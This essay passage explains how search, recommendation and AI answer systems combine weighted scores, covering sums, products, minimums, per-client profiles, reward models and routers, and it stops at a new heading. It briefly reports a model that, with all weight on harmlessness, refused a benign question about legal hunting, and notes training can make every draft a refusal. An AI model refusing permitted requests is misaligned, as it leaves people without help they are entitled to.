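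Suppose an agent last retrieved the memory of cleaning the room just now and the memory of asking a crush out a day ago, and both are equally relevant. Their recency scores are 1.0 and 0.89. If these two memories are the extremes of the pool, each gets 1 on one attribute and 0 on the other, so they tie. The one-day difference in recency cancels the whole difference in importance. If the pool also contains a memory of middling importance that the agent last retrieved two weeks ago, the crush memory scores 1.86 and the cleaning memory scores 1, before relevance is added. On *AURA*'s fixed scale, the difference in importance adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the crush memory's lead, whatever else is in the pool.

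Later work mostly still adds the scores but changes the weights. *Learn to Memorize* (2025) criticises the fixed, hand-set weights and trains a component that adjusts them for each situation and memory. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the formula for coding agents, with weights of 3 for relevance, 2 for importance and 0.5 for recency. The researchers compared the formula with four other ways of managing a limited memory, counting how often an agent repeated an identical tool call. On the eight tasks that every method completed, no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The importance ratings alone took 285 extra calls to a model. Each method ran only once per task, and the methods differed in more than their scoring, so the study can't show whether the formula is good.

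Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, found a clearer benefit from better weights. Their system had to choose which 30% of a long chat history to keep without seeing the user's later questions. In 479 cases, learned weights on four attributes kept 77.0% of the passages needed later, equal weights 65.7%, and recency alone 36.8%. A neural network using the same four attributes could have learned products or thresholds, but its result differed from the learned weighted sum's by only 0.3 percentage points. Chen and Cheng prefer the sum because anyone can see from its weights which attributes raise a passage's score.

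That is good evidence that adding scores is adequate for predicting which memories an agent will need, a task where predictions can be checked against a correct answer. A newsroom has no such answer when it decides whether freshness can make up for unreliability. A rule that predicts its editors' past clicks well could still allow a trade-off they would reject if asked.

### The balanced candidate that never wins

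A weighted sum cannot produce some rankings, whatever the weights. Suppose a system scores three draft answers on accuracy and clarity. The first is perfectly accurate but incomprehensible, (1, 0). The second is perfectly clear but wrong, (0, 1). The third is mediocre at both, (0.45, 0.45), and no positive weights will rank it first.

If accuracy has weight *w* and clarity has weight 1 − *w*, the accurate draft's total is *w* and the clear draft's is 1 − *w*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more. The balanced draft's total is 0.45*w* + 0.45(1 − *w*) = 0.45 whatever *w* is, so it can never come first, even though it may be the only draft of any use to the reader. An operator therefore can't fix the problem by adjusting the weights.

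Multiplying the scores fixes this. With equal weights, the balanced draft scores 0.45 and the other two score 0. Requiring at least 0.3 on both attributes also works, since only the balanced draft meets that minimum.

Perini, Langville and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Set Decomposition for Weighted Rank Aggregation*, name the weighted sum and the weighted Tchebychev rule as the two most common ways of applying weights to several goals. The Tchebychev rule measures how far a candidate falls short of the ideal on each attribute, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and ranks candidates by their largest result, lowest first. With equal weights, the balanced draft's largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 and the others' is 0.5, so the balanced draft wins. It wins whenever the weight on accuracy is between about 0.36 and 0.64. This rule suits an operator who judges an answer by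 its weakest point.

Perini and colleagues also show how few of the possible orders can be produced by changing the weights. In their example, a company ranks five cancer treatments by simplicity, effectiveness and quality of life, and a patient's weights combine the three rankings. Five treatments can be ordered in 120 ways, and they find that the weights can produce only seven. However, they mistake the list of treatments in order of quality of life for the list of their positions, so temozolomide, which is last for quality of life, is treated as second. With the correct positions, the weights can produce eight orders, and equal weights put pembrolizumab first instead of temozolomide. The general point still holds, because eight is also far fewer than 120. Listing the possible results before anyone argues about weights shows which outcomes the weights can affect, and a wrong result at the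 top is easier to spot in a list of eight orders than in a table of averages.

### Products and source reliability

When scores are multiplied, a drop of a given size matters more if the score is already low. With the newsroom's weights, a source whose reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.7 needs a recency score about 5% higher to keep its place, while one that falls from 0.2 to 0.1 needs a recency score 32% higher. A source with zero reliability gets a combined score of zero, however recent it is.

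For their medical search, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose to multiply each document's closeness to the query by a reliability value for its type of source. The values are 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. An AI-generated page must therefore be more than three times as close to the query as a peer-reviewed paper to rank above it. Across ten queries on the 120 documents, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, and the first result was always relevant.

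The product did much less against misinformation. The researchers had planted ten documents containing false medical claims, all labelled as user posts or AI-generated text. These documents took 16 of the 50 places in the ten top-five lists when ranked by closeness alone, and 14 when ranked by the product. Results improved for four queries, stayed the same for four and got worse for two. The researchers suggest that in those last two, the multiplier pushed down accurate documents with low reliability values and let misleading ones move up.

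A minimum requirement of 0.5 would have done better on this test, because every planted document had a value of 0.30 or 0.40 and would have been removed. It would also have removed every honest user post, and might have left some lists with fewer than five results. Neither rule protects against false labels, since an author who passes off a post as peer-reviewed gets 0.95 under both.

The increase from 48% to 72% is weak evidence for products in general. The researchers tested only ten queries and did no significance test. They didn't check their reliability values against any independent measure of credibility, and they didn't compare the product with a sum.

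*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds reliability to relevance instead of multiplying the two. A source's reliability rises when its documents contribute to correct answers and falls when they contribute to wrong ones. The system scales reliability to the pool, then adds it to the relevance score using fixed weights. In simulations with planted errors, the whole system did 10.7% better than a centralised version, but the two differed in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to the sum.

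Sums and products differ most on reliable documents about the wrong subject. Suppose a peer-reviewed paper that is nearly off topic scores 0.1 for relevance and 0.95 for reliability, while a user post that answers the question scores 0.6 and 0.4. Adding the scores with a weight of 0.5 each ranks the paper higher, by 0.525 to 0.50. Multiplying them ranks the post higher, by 0.24 to 0.095. Multiplying is more sensible for these two attributes, because reliability doesn't help if the document doesn't address the question.

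Products work badly when scores are scaled to the pool, because the lowest score becomes 0. If every source is between 0.90 and 0.95 on reliability, the one at 0.90 gets a 0, and so does its combined score, even though it is only slightly less reliable than the others. OpenSearch replaces a 0 with 0.001, but this hardly helps. A document that is best on meaning and lowest on keywords scores 0.50 with OpenSearch's default, the ordinary average. It scores 0.03 with the geometric mean, which is a form of product, and 0.002 with the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. The operator can switch between the three with a single setting.

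### Minimum requirements and strict priority

A minimum requirement excludes any document that scores too low on one criterion, whatever its other scores. Weaviate lets the operator set one for similarity in meaning. If the maximum distance is 0.3, Weaviate leaves out any document further than that from the query, however well its keywords match. Weaviate provides no such limit for keyword scores, because they have no fixed range and the same number can be good for one query and poor for another.

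Minimums make no sense for scores scaled to the candidate pool, for the same reason. The worst source always gets 0 and the best always gets 1, so any minimum above 0 would reject at least one source even if all were excellent, and accept at least one even if all were terrible.

The drawback of a minimum is that a tiny difference in score can exclude a source entirely. The news report scores 0.5 on reliability, so it leads the newsroom's list with a minimum of 0.50 and is excluded with a minimum of 0.51. If the reliability score could easily be wrong by 0.1, whether readers see the report depends on chance. An operator can reduce this problem by sending borderline sources to a person for review, or by showing them with a warning. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens when no source meets the minimum. A hospital might prefer an empty page to an anonymous post, while a newsroom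 covering an earthquake might want the posts, clearly labelled.

Strict priority goes further than a minimum requirement because it allows no trade-offs, even at high scores. When reliability has priority, a source that scores 0.91 on it beats one that scores 0.90 but is far more relevant and ten years newer. Lower-priority values count only in an exact tie, which is rare when scores have two decimal places. Few people who say "reliability comes first" mean a rule this strict. A weighted sum could imitate a strict order of reliability, relevance and recency, but if scores came in steps of 0.01, the weights would have to be about 10,201 to 101 to 1.

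Strict priority works better with categories. If the newsroom treats every source above 0.8 as equally reliable, the guidance and the review tie on reliability, and the guidance ranks first because it is more recent. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's source types would also produce ties, since all peer-reviewed papers share one value. However, a small difference between sources can still have a large effect if it crosses a category boundary, as it can with a minimum requirement.

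### Which rule fits which value

A sum fits attributes that people would trade against each other at the same rate across their whole range. Recency and depth of coverage are often like this among sources that are all good enough to use. A quick check is to describe the worst candidate that the sum could rank first and ask whether anyone would defend that ranking. For the newsroom, that is a source with perfect relevance and recency but no reliability, which scores 0.8 and beats the official guidance. If the editors wouldn't defend that ranking, a sum alone is the wrong rule for reliability.

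Multiplying scores suits attributes that are worth little without each other, such as relevance and reliability. It needs fixed scales on which zero means the attribute is absent, and scores that are accurate near the bottom, where small errors distort the result most.

Minimum requirements suit duties and limits, such as a legal ban, a patient's safety or the accuracy that a fast answer must reach before its speed counts. They need a trustworthy measure, a fixed scale and a plan for when no result meets them. Strict priority is rarely right for finely graded scores, though it can work for a few broad categories when people agree that one value should always come first.

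For many systems, the best design is to apply a few minimum requirements first and then rank whatever passes by a weighted sum. The minimums exclude candidates that should be rejected however well they score on other criteria, and the sum handles the ordinary trade-offs, with weights that people can read and dispute. The newsroom could set a minimum of 0.3 for reliability, which would remove the rumour and keep the news report and the preprint.

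Software can choose a rule automatically, but it should do so only for attributes that estimate the same thing. Instaclustr's *OpenSearch 3.7 faster vectors and smarter hybrid search* describes a tool that can try 82 combinations of scaling method, rule and weights. That is reasonable for keyword and meaning scores, because both estimate whether a document answers the query, and developers can use test queries to find the combination that estimates it best. Reliability and recency are different things that people want, so the choice between a sum and a product affects whether a fresh rumour may outrank official guidance. If the tool made that choice, the result would depend on what the people who marked the test queries happened to prefer.

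## Giving different clients different weights

A hospital and a newsroom can share one search system even if they weigh freshness and reliability differently. The system stores a weight profile for each client and applies it when that client sends a request.

### One set of scores, many profiles

For each request, the system identifies the client, loads its profile, gathers candidates, looks up their attribute scores, multiplies the scores by the profile's weights and sorts the results. Only loading the profile, multiplying and sorting are specific to the client, and these steps take very little computation. In a feed ranked by human values, a language model needs to score each post only once, however many people see it. Each new user adds 19 numbers, so the weights of a million users would fit in under 100 megabytes.

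Jahanbakhsh and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary users. Jeanne gives caring a weight of 1 and Jeff gives it −1. A post labelled 6 for caring scores 6 for Jeanne and −6 for Jeff, so it goes to the top of one feed and the bottom of the other. Real profiles also changed feeds a great deal. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average rank correlation with X's original order was 0.06, close to zero.

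A drawback of sharing the scores is that recalibrating one criterion affects every client. If the operator recalibrates reliability and doubles the spread of its scores, its effective weight also doubles, even for clients whose profiles nobody has changed.

A client's ranking can also contain a weight that the client never set. Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2018), in *Popularity-Aware Item Weighting for Long-Tail Recommendation*, describe a recommender that adds the operator's preferences to the user's:

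score = (1 − α) × the user's predicted rating + α × the operator's preference for the item

They used the second term to promote less popular films, but point out that it could equally be a profit margin. Suppose one product has a predicted rating of 0.9 and a margin of 0.2, and another has a rating of 0.8 and a margin of 0.6. With α at 0.25, the second product ranks higher, scoring 0.75 against 0.725. The user sees a personal recommendation and can't tell from the list that the margin decided the order.

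### Boosts and exclusions in search products

Search products seldom offer a weight for reliability, but most let people raise, lower or remove particular websites. Brave, which runs its own search engine, has one of the most detailed systems. Its "Goggles" are lists of rules that boost or downrank matching pages with a strength from 1 to 10, or discard them. A developer can send up to three lists with each request, so one program can serve many clients by sending different lists for each. Goggles work for web search, news search and LLM Context, Brave's search service for language models.

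When these rules conflict, Brave applies one of them instead of adding them up like weights. If one rule boosts a site by 2 and another downranks it by 3, Brave applies the boost, whereas a sum would leave a small penalty. A rule discarding that particular site overrides both. Brave's *Getting Started* explains that boosts take precedence because Goggles are meant to bring up more content. The guide also ranks a plain downrank above a downrank of 2, while the developer documentation gives precedence to higher strengths and mentions no exception. Anyone combining lists should test how two downranks interact. When Goggles launched, Brave allowed only one at a time because instructions from several could conflict in ways that surprised people.

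By default, a site that no rule mentions can still appear if it is very relevant. Adding a one-line general discard rule limits results to the listed sites, which excludes most of the web.

Ordinary users get simpler settings. According to Brave's help page *Rerank*, a user can raise or discard domains, and the browser stores these choices in cookies. Brave turns the choices into a temporary Goggle for each search. Kagi's *Website Info & Personalized Results* lists five settings for a site: block, lower, normal, higher and pin to the top. DuckDuckGo lets people block up to five domains.

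Operators can also set boosts for everyone who uses their service. In the search database Upstash, a boost of 5 makes a condition count five times as much towards a document's score, and a negative boost pushes matching documents down, according to Upstash's *$boost*. Google Cloud's *Boost results* describes boosts that multiply a product's relevance score on shopping sites.

Google's main search engine varies results between users without asking them for rules. Google's *6 ways to get a more customized Search experience* explains that relevant sites rank higher for users who visit them often, so each user has a kind of profile that they didn't write.

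### Choosing a draft with the client's weights

The same method works for answers that a language model writes. A reward model scores answers, and developers mostly use it to train language models. Many reward models give a single number, which doesn't show whether an answer scored well for being correct or for being long. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one that scores each answer on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network sets the weights based on the question. Safety should get more weight when a question invites a dangerous answer, and less when it is a maths problem. An operator could replace these weights with a client's profile, because the model produces the 19 scores before it combines them.

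Suppose a model writes three drafts about the new treatment. In their profiles for answers, the hospital and the newsroom both give accuracy a weight of 0.5. The hospital gives completeness 0.4 and brevity 0.1, and the newsroom reverses those two weights.

| Draft | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity | Hospital total | Newsroom total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account with doses | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
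| Short summary | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Chatty explanation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The hospital gets the full account and the newsroom gets the summary. Engineers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) provides evidence that it matters whose preferences are used to choose between drafts. It compared a personalised ranking model with four general reward models, including the one from Wang and colleagues, on nine datasets. Each model picked one of up to 64 drafts, which was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its wording matched a reference text. With 64 drafts, the personalised model beat the best general one on every dataset, by 0.010 to 0.048. On three datasets of short texts, extra drafts hardly helped the general models, and one model's scores fell by as much as 0.038. However, overlap in wording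 mostly rewards matching a style, so we can conclude little about whether personal weights produce more accurate answers.

### Weights fixed in training, and how to reopen them

Best-of-N selection keeps the weights outside the language model, where an operator can change them before the next request. Developers can also use weights during training, adjusting the model until its answers earn high weighted totals. The trade-off then becomes part of the model's billions of parameters, so a client who wants more caution can't get it by raising a separate weight.

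Training a separate model for each profile avoids this problem but takes a lot of computing time. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed 102 hours on a graphics processor to train models for 11 mixes of harmlessness and helpfulness.

In 2023 Ramé and colleagues introduced Rewarded Soups, which needs less training because it trains only one model per attribute. For helpfulness and harmlessness, two models start from the same parameters, and each is trained on one of the attributes. For a client who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, the operator multiplies every parameter of the helpful model by 0.7 and the matching parameter of the harmless one by 0.3, then adds them. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Rewarded Soups took 18.5 hours. The method relies on averaged parameters producing averaged behaviour, but no training step ensures this. Bone Soups,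 a 2025 successor, trains each starting model on an uneven mix of attributes, such as 70% and 30%, and calculates the blending proportions from those mixes.

More recent methods train one model to read the weights from its prompt. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model both for a high weighted total and for scores in the requested proportions. The second reward addresses a weakness of training on the weighted total alone. In a toy task where a fisherman could fish or gather wood, agents trained that way often concentrated on one of the two, whatever mix the researchers requested.

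He and colleagues tested how well the weights controlled the answers by trying 11 weight settings and checking whether the results came out in the same order as the weights. The rank correlation was 1.00 for their model and 0.98 for Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method. Rewarded Soups fell short on only one of the two pairs of attributes. Its correlation there was 0.96, which means that one of the 55 possible pairs of settings was in the wrong order. So Rewarded Soups already moved answers in the requested direction nearly every time.

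The newer model's advantage was that its results varied more between settings and its answers were better by the researchers' measures. The average distance between the results of different settings was 1.52, compared with 1.01. Hypervolume, which measures how wide a range of score combinations a method can match or beat, was 12.2, compared with 7.5.

A client can't tell from a perfect rank correlation how much changing a weight will change the answers. Raising the harmlessness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 may barely alter them, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 may alter them completely. The results are also averages over many prompts, and reward models, not people, scored the answers.

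Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, puts a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the question. During training, it concentrates on the mixes that the model currently handles worst. It took 8.95 hours, less than half as long as Rewarded Soups. It generally matched or beat the methods they compared it with, though they didn't test it against He and colleagues' model.

Answers can change unevenly as the weights shift. In one example, the model was asked which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With helpfulness and harmlessness at 50% each, it gave a similar list and added advice about laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

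Writing percentages in a prompt isn't enough. When Lee and colleagues gave the same sentences to the base model, which lacked this training, its answers barely changed. The trained model's answers covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of attributes it had not trained on. The base model dates from 2023, and newer ones follow instructions much better, so an operator should repeat the test on its own model before relying on either result.

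Some sliders also offer no real choice. In Lee and colleagues' summarising task, many settings gave results that were worse on both attributes than another setting's, because the two attributes, how well a summary captured the main point and how faithful it was to the original, hardly conflicted.

A system can also steer a language model as it writes, without changing the model itself. Reward models score the possible continuations at each step, and the client's weights set how much each score affects the choice. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a separate reward model for each attribute, while *UniARM* (2026) uses one for all of them. *MATO* (2026) accepts attributes in plain language, such as "use concise language", each with its own weight, because building a reward model for every new preference takes many resources.

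Steering takes less compute than writing 64 drafts but may achieve much less. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, steering a single draft did better than an unselected draft on most datasets but worse than picking the best of four.

### What a profile cannot change

Like any set of weights, a profile affects only the candidates the system has gathered. Brave applies Goggles to a set of pages that depends on the query. The set can contain tens of thousands of pages, but Brave doesn't guarantee that it includes every page a client wants. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. The posts they used came from X's "For You" feed, so a user who gave caring the highest weight got the most caring of the posts X had already selected for engagement.

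Abdollahpouri and colleagues measured how hard this limit can be to overcome. One of their two main algorithms recommended only 1.35% of the less popular films to anyone. Raising α to 0.5 increased those films' share of the average list to about 20%, but the algorithm still recommended only 1.43% of them. It was most likely showing the same few films to more people. The other algorithm started at 23.7% and reached 49.7%, so switching algorithms increased the range of less popular films recommended far more than raising α in the first one did.

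Errors in the shared scores affect every client. Suppose the system mistakes the preprint about the new treatment for a peer-reviewed paper and raises its reliability score from 0.4 to 0.95. The preprint's total rises from 0.60 to 0.93 at the hospital and from 0.80 to 0.91 in the newsroom, which puts it at the top of both lists. The error changes the hospital's total more because the hospital's profile gives the most weight to reliability.

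When a language model does the scoring, a text's quality on one attribute can also distort its score on another. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, describe a model that marked down a summary's relevance partly because the summary was disjointed. To measure this effect, they compared texts that were about equally good on every attribute with texts whose quality varied from attribute to attribute. A judge that scored each attribute independently would agree with human ratings equally well in both groups. On the factual consistency of news summaries, the correlation with human ratings differed between the groups by 0.12 to 0.22 for three general-purpose judges, but by only 0.05 to 0.06 for a method that checks each factual claim separately. The effect was common across the models and tasks they tested.

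A client who weights only relevance may therefore also be rewarding smooth prose. An operator can sometimes correct for this if it also measures the quality that is influencing the relevance score. Wang and colleagues found that most of their 19 scores rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple that removed the correlation. To make a similar correction, a client would have to know about the influence and be able to set a negative weight.

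Averaging several judges removes less error than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language models overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Filters also limit what a profile can change. In Google Cloud's shopping search, a relevance filter removes microwaves from the results of a search for refrigerators, and no boost can restore them. Similarly, if a model's training makes it refuse a question, all 64 drafts may be refusals, and the client's weights can only select among them.

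### The case for different weights and the case against

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) argues for variation using the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that gives the two answers in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time. To please everyone, the system has to know who is asking.

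Their reward model learns shared features from many people's choices, then fits a small set of weights to each new person from a few examples. They note that a single shared model is often better when everybody agrees, because it needs less data. When people differ, the system needs many different raters, since no number of extra examples from the same raters shows what everyone else wants.

Mistakes also have different consequences for different clients. One compromise profile would serve both a hospital and a newsroom badly, because a hospital that acts on a bad preprint can harm patients, while a newsroom that waits six months for a systematic review has no story.

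This argument is weaker for questions of fact. If 51% of people believe a treatment works and 49% believe it doesn't, giving each group its preferred answer satisfies both groups but misinforms one of them.

Suppose that, for each of the two profiles, the system passes the top two sources on the new treatment to a language model, which writes an answer. The hospital's answer is based on the systematic review and the official guidance, and the newsroom's on the news report and the preprint, so the answers have no source in common. If the review found that the treatment fails and the news report calls it a breakthrough, the two clients may get opposite answers from the same system, and neither has any reason to suspect it.

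Brave responds to worries about echo chambers by saying that applying a Goggle is a conscious act, whereas most personalisation happens without people noticing. That is a good defence for people who pick their own rules. Kagi users can also switch personalisation off for a single search, DuckDuckGo users can temporarily show blocked sites, and Brave marks the results that a Goggle has affected. But Brave's defence doesn't apply to a nurse whose hospital set the profile, or to someone who reads a generated answer and never sees the list behind it. They can't see a Goggle that a developer adds to each request, just as they can't see Google's automatic promotion of familiar sites.

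### Purpose or concealment

A fair rule should let the hospital and the newsroom use different weights, but should stop a drug company from using a profile that demotes unfavourable trials of its own product. One possible test is whether a source's score would change if its conclusion were reversed but its methods, author, date and subject stayed the same. If it would, the weights favour a conclusion rather than express a purpose.

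The hospital and newsroom profiles pass, and the drug company's fails. The test also gives the right result when the evidence is lopsided. A profile that weights reliability heavily pushes down nearly every source claiming that vaccines cause autism. This is legitimate, because an equally careful study that found a link would rank just as high as one that found none. A rule requiring equal numbers of sources on each side would wrongly reject this profile.

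Proxies for an article's conclusion are harder to judge. Brave Search has Goggles called "News From The Left" and "News From The Right". MakeUseOf's *Brave Launches Goggles to Improve Searches* says the left-wing one boosts outlets rated left or lean left by AllSides, a media-rating company. Reversing one article's conclusion wouldn't change its outlet's rating, so the profile technically passes. But on many political questions, an outlet's leaning predicts what it will conclude. The operator should therefore also ask whether it would still want to use an attribute that no longer predicted conclusions. Reliability would still be useful for most purposes, but political leaning usually would not.

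These Goggles are still defensible for someone who chooses one by name to see how one side covers a story. According to a Brave help page, the second boosts right-leaning sources without demoting or removing left-leaning ones, although MakeUseOf describes it as showing results only from the right. Applying the same profile to an AI assistant's answer about yesterday's election without telling the user would be concealment. The audience also matters when a company excludes its competitors, which Brave's developer documentation suggests for brand monitoring. This may suit a marketing team tracking its own coverage, but it would mislead customers who ask a shopping assistant what is available.

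The reversal test is too strict for entertainment. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system, a post that opposes protecting nature scores 0 for that value, so any weight on nature favours the conclusion that nature should be protected. That is harmless in a feed someone reads for pleasure, so the test should apply only when people rely on the results to establish a fact or make a decision.

It is also too lenient about money, because it allows a weight on a product's profit margin, which doesn't depend on any source's conclusion. Most shoppers would object to that. A second condition excludes such a weight by requiring weights that the people relying on the results would still accept if someone explained them.

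Even a profile that meets both conditions can hide evidence by accident. The newsroom has a good reason to favour recency, and its editors would happily explain it, but the systematic review still ranks last and never reaches the language model. An operator can prevent this by always sending the model the most reliable source that contradicts the top result, whatever the client's profile. The newsroom's model would then receive one extra passage, the review, along with the two newer sources. This rule depends on software that can recognise a contradiction, and it can't supply a source that the search never found.

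## Speed against accuracy

A client's profile can also set how long the system works on an answer. Language models usually make fewer mistakes on hard questions when they spend longer reasoning, so someone has to decide how much delay a better answer is worth. Many services leave this to a router, which picks the model that handles each request.

### The price of an error

Suppose a fast model answers in 2 seconds and is right 90% of the time, while a slow one takes 60 seconds and is right 97% of the time. Choosing the slow model adds 58 seconds to the wait and lowers the chance of an error by 0.07. If an error is as bad for the user as waiting E seconds, the slow model is worth using when 0.07 × E is more than 58, which means E must be more than about 829 seconds, or roughly 14 minutes.

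Someone looking up which film an actor was in might lose a minute to a wrong answer. The slow model would save this person about 4 seconds on average (0.07 × 60) but take 58 seconds longer to answer. A pharmacist checking whether two drugs interact might need two hours to correct a mistake, even if a colleague catches it in time, so the slow model would save the pharmacist an average of 504 seconds (0.07 × 7,200). The pharmacist should therefore use the slow model and the other person the fast one, even though each model is equally fast and accurate for both people.

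Any weight on speed implies how much waiting is as bad as an error, whether or not anyone works it out. Suppose an operator scores speed from 1 for an instant answer down to 0 for one that takes a minute, and gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3. The fast model then scores 0.92 and the slow one 0.68. Under these weights, an error lowers the score by 0.7 and a minute's wait lowers it by 0.3, so a wrong answer is only as bad as 140 seconds of waiting. The slow model wins only if accuracy has a weight above 0.93, though many people would read 0.7 to 0.3 as putting accuracy first. To match the pharmacist's two hours, the weight on accuracy would have to be about 0.992.

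As with recency, the range of the scale matters. If the speed score reached 0 at ten minutes instead of one, an error would count as much as 23 minutes of waiting, and the slow model would win. An operator can prevent this confusion by asking people directly how long they would wait to avoid one wrong answer, then calculating the weights from that.

The value of waiting depends on the gap in accuracy between the two models. If the fast one were right 95% of the time, waiting would make sense only if avoiding an error were worth more than 48 minutes. Fast models are improving, which can narrow the gap. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts, OpenAI found that answers with a factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, its fastest model in that family, than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. With the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, they were 68% less common. If the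 older model made an error in 10% of its answers, Luna would make one in 3.8% and Sol in 3.2%. Waiting an extra 58 seconds for Sol would then make sense only if avoiding an error were worth more than 2.7 hours.

The accuracy gap between the fast and slow models also varies from question to question. If both are certain to answer correctly, waiting for the slow one is pointless, however serious an error would be. A router therefore has to estimate how much the slow model would help with each question, as well as take into account how serious an error would be.

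### Routers that take weights

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Model Lock-in*, describe a router called ZeroRouter that accepts weights directly. For each question, it predicts every available model's chance of answering correctly, its cost and its delay. It estimates the delay by adding the time a model takes to start writing to the expected length of its answer multiplied by its time per token (a word or part of a word). It then favours the models with the highest score:

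score = (accuracy weight × chance of being right) − (cost weight × cost) − (latency weight × delay)

Developers choose the three weights, which add up to 1. One mix the researchers used was 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for latency (delay). With this mix, an error is as bad as 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 seconds of delay if latency is measured in seconds, or 2.5 minutes if it is measured in minutes.

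ZeroRouter also lets developers limit total cost and total delay, and set a minimum for accuracy. But the minimum applies to the average over all questions, so it gives little protection to a pharmacist with a hard question. If nine questions in ten are easy and the router gets 99% of those right, it can meet a minimum of 95% while getting only 59% of the hard ones right.

In *RouteWeaver* (October 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of raising the weight on cost. Their router is a small language model that passes questions to six other models. It can call one model once, call several in turn, or organise them as a team. During training it received one reward for each correct answer and another for keeping the cost of a correct answer down, and a weight set the balance between the two.

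The last column of the table shows the money saved per extra error in moving from one row to the next, for a hypothetical service that spends $10 per 1,000 questions when the weight on cost is zero.

| Weight on low cost | Average accuracy | Cost saved | Accuracy lost | Saving per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 60.4% | 23% | 1.0 point | $0.23 |
| 0.3 | 58.3% | 61% | 3.1 points | $0.18 |
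| 0.5 | 50.2% | 86% | 11.2 points | $0.03 |

The first two steps save fairly similar amounts per added error. The third saves another $2.50 but causes 81 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about 3 cents. The weights don't show this difference, because they rise by the same amount in the second and third steps.

These results cover the price of the calls to the six models, not delay, and exclude the router's own computation. Five calls made in parallel cost about as much as five made in sequence but can finish in the time of the slowest one, so a cheaper setting isn't necessarily faster. The weight is also fixed during training, so a client can't change it for one urgent question, and an operator who wants several settings has to train a router for each.

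### When the provider gains from a worse choice

Whoever runs the router also pays for the computing, and may prefer a model that is worse for the user. In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) worked out mathematically when this happens. In the analysis, a provider has a standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model. The user pays a flat subscription, so each attempt takes time but no extra money. If an attempt fails, the user either tries again or gives up. Giving up also hurts the provider, because the user might cancel.

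If both models are worth the wait, the user keeps trying until one succeeds. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average. The provider therefore prefers the model with the lower cost per attempt divided by *p*, and the user prefers the one with the lower delay divided by *p*. Mahmood proves that in this case their interests match exactly when the same model is better on both measures. They can easily differ, as with these invented figures:

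| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Delay per attempt | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Provider's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 4 cents |
| Average delay until success | 33 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Average cost until success | 3.3 cents | 4.4 cents |

The provider saves 1.1 cents by choosing the standard model, but the user waits 11 seconds longer. If losing the user would cost little, the provider may choose the standard model even when only the reasoning model is worth the user's wait.

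Mahmood's second result is that a provider can save money by slowing its models on purpose. Suppose a user who gives up costs the provider 2 cents on average. If users keep trying until they succeed, the provider pays an average of 3.3 cents per task with the standard model. If it slows both models so much that users quit after one failure, it pays 1 cent for the attempt plus 70% of 2 cents, or 2.4 cents. This saves nearly a cent per task, but 70% of the tasks fail. Mahmood proves that such slowing never raises the provider's costs if losing a user costs no more than the cheaper model's average cost until success (here 3.3 cents). The suggested protections are users' readiness to cancel, guarantees from the provider, and letting users choose the model.

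The proofs establish an incentive, but Mahmood presents no evidence that any provider acts on it. The proofs also assume that users know how the provider routes their questions and that each attempt is equally likely to succeed. But a model that can't do a particular proof may fail every time.

The most important assumption for someone setting weights is that users can tell when an answer is wrong. If they can, then after an error the user only has to try again. With the earlier figures, the fast model takes 2.2 seconds per success and the slow one 62, so every user would prefer the fast one. The assumption roughly holds for the film question but is badly wrong for a pharmacist who acts on an error without noticing it.

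### What users and tools ask for

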